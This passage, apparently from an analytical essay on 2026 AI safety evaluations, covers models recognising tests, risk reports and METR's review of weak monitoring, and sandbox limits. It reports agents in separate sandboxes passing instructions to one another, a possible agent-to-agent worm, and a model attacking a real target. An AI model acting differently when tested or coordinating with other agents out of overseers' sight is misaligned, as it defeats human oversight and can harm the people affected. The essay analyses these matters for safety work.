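If m is 1.6% and w is 43%, the true rate would be 2.8%, which is not drastically worse. If w were 96%, the true rate would be 40%. Neither value of w comes from Siren, and many models that suspect a test may not change their behaviour. But the calculation shows why a low rate becomes less reassuring as more models recognise the test.

Siren may also overstate the danger. O'Rahilly told WIRED that, in other experiments, Claude behaved more responsibly when it thought a scenario was real. That finding is hard to reconcile with the replay of the institute's July test, where Mythos 5 attacked just as often after learning that its target was a real person. The experiments may have involved different models, and an attack exercise differs from Siren's routine software development and operations tasks. Nobody can yet say with confidence whether the figures are too high or too low.

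More realistic tests would help, but they are difficult to make. UK AISI developed a tool that imitates a model's working environment, and models could not reliably tell real tasks run through it from the original records. The models could still recognise the invented safety scenarios to some extent. The institute found no sabotage of research by three older Claude models. In another study, Anthropic tried to reduce this problem by choosing examples in which the model never mentioned a test, but acknowledged that this did not come close to ruling out subtler awareness of being tested.

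### Safety that rests on limited ability

Anthropic relies more on its models' dispositions than on barriers, as Yudkowsky would recommend. Its August 2026 *Risk Report* calls it "very unlikely" that its models have a severe hidden tendency to work against people across many situations. If they did, the report judges it only "somewhat likely" that something would prevent a catastrophe.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from the company's earlier rating of very low. The company attributes the change to greater uncertainty after the summer's incidents.

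METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the risk report in October. Its best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and it was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested.

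This is nearly the opposite of what the non-adversarial principle requires. If a model is safe because it can't do much harm, a harmful search might run and find nothing, and nobody would learn that r is high until b rises. METR found that the evidence does not rule out such a search by Anthropic's models, but it did not find that they are running one.

Limited ability is also a temporary protection. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, to be a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks where a computer can check the result, but still unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development. One limitation listed in Anthropic's risk report is that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models get larger.

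The order in which alignment and abilities improve matters to a designer. If alignment improves first, each new model will be less inclined to look for a way out and will not use its added skill against people. If abilities improve first, the designer depends on barriers just as searches become good enough to find their flaws. Siren's results are encouraging because misuse fell while abilities grew, but the comparison covers one company's models over a short period.

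### Whether a sandbox is enough

A sandbox limits which systems an agent can reach, but not what it may do in them. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) gives the example of an agent that handled bookings for a gym. Its permissions specified which service it could call, but not whose reservation it could act on. A stricter sandbox would not have solved this, because the agent had a legitimate reason to use the booking service. Each action also needs a check on who asked for it and what it affects.

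Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, raises a different problem in a passage that Willison quotes. He points out that OpenAI's agents were in separate sandboxes but could still leave instructions for one another through something they shared, and that these instructions changed what the other agents did. Separate sandboxes are therefore not enough to keep agents from influencing one another.

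Green thinks the same could happen outside laboratories. Personal AI agents share email, messages and documents, which he says could let a worm, a program that spreads itself from one computer to the next, move among them. Green notes that OpenAI has published evidence that models will pass on text of this kind, though nobody had yet seen such an attack in real use. This is a serious objection to relying on sandboxes for useful agents, since most such agents need to communicate with somebody. It also complicates the non-adversarial approach, because an agent that has never looked for a way out might start if another agent told it to.

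Ritika Verma of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American research group, thinks companies have concentrated too much on locking systems down since the summer. In *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, Verma (2026) argues that containment depends on people's ability to detect a loss of control, which has not kept pace with what AI can do.

OpenAI's case only partly supports her. One of its teams saw a sign of trouble in an agent's message in late May, but failed to understand or act on it. By Green's account, the company acted only in early July, after the agents' traffic had crashed a system they were using. Similarly, the blogger Alderson quotes Anthropic's admission that human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms.

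Anthropic's own incidents fit Verma's argument better. Its first search of 141,000 transcripts relied on an AI agent and missed a set of tests that had been online. The company later widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review 9.2 million of them, and found no further incidents of similar severity. The fourth incident had happened in January, but Anthropic didn't find the missing transcripts until August, while gathering material to share with METR.
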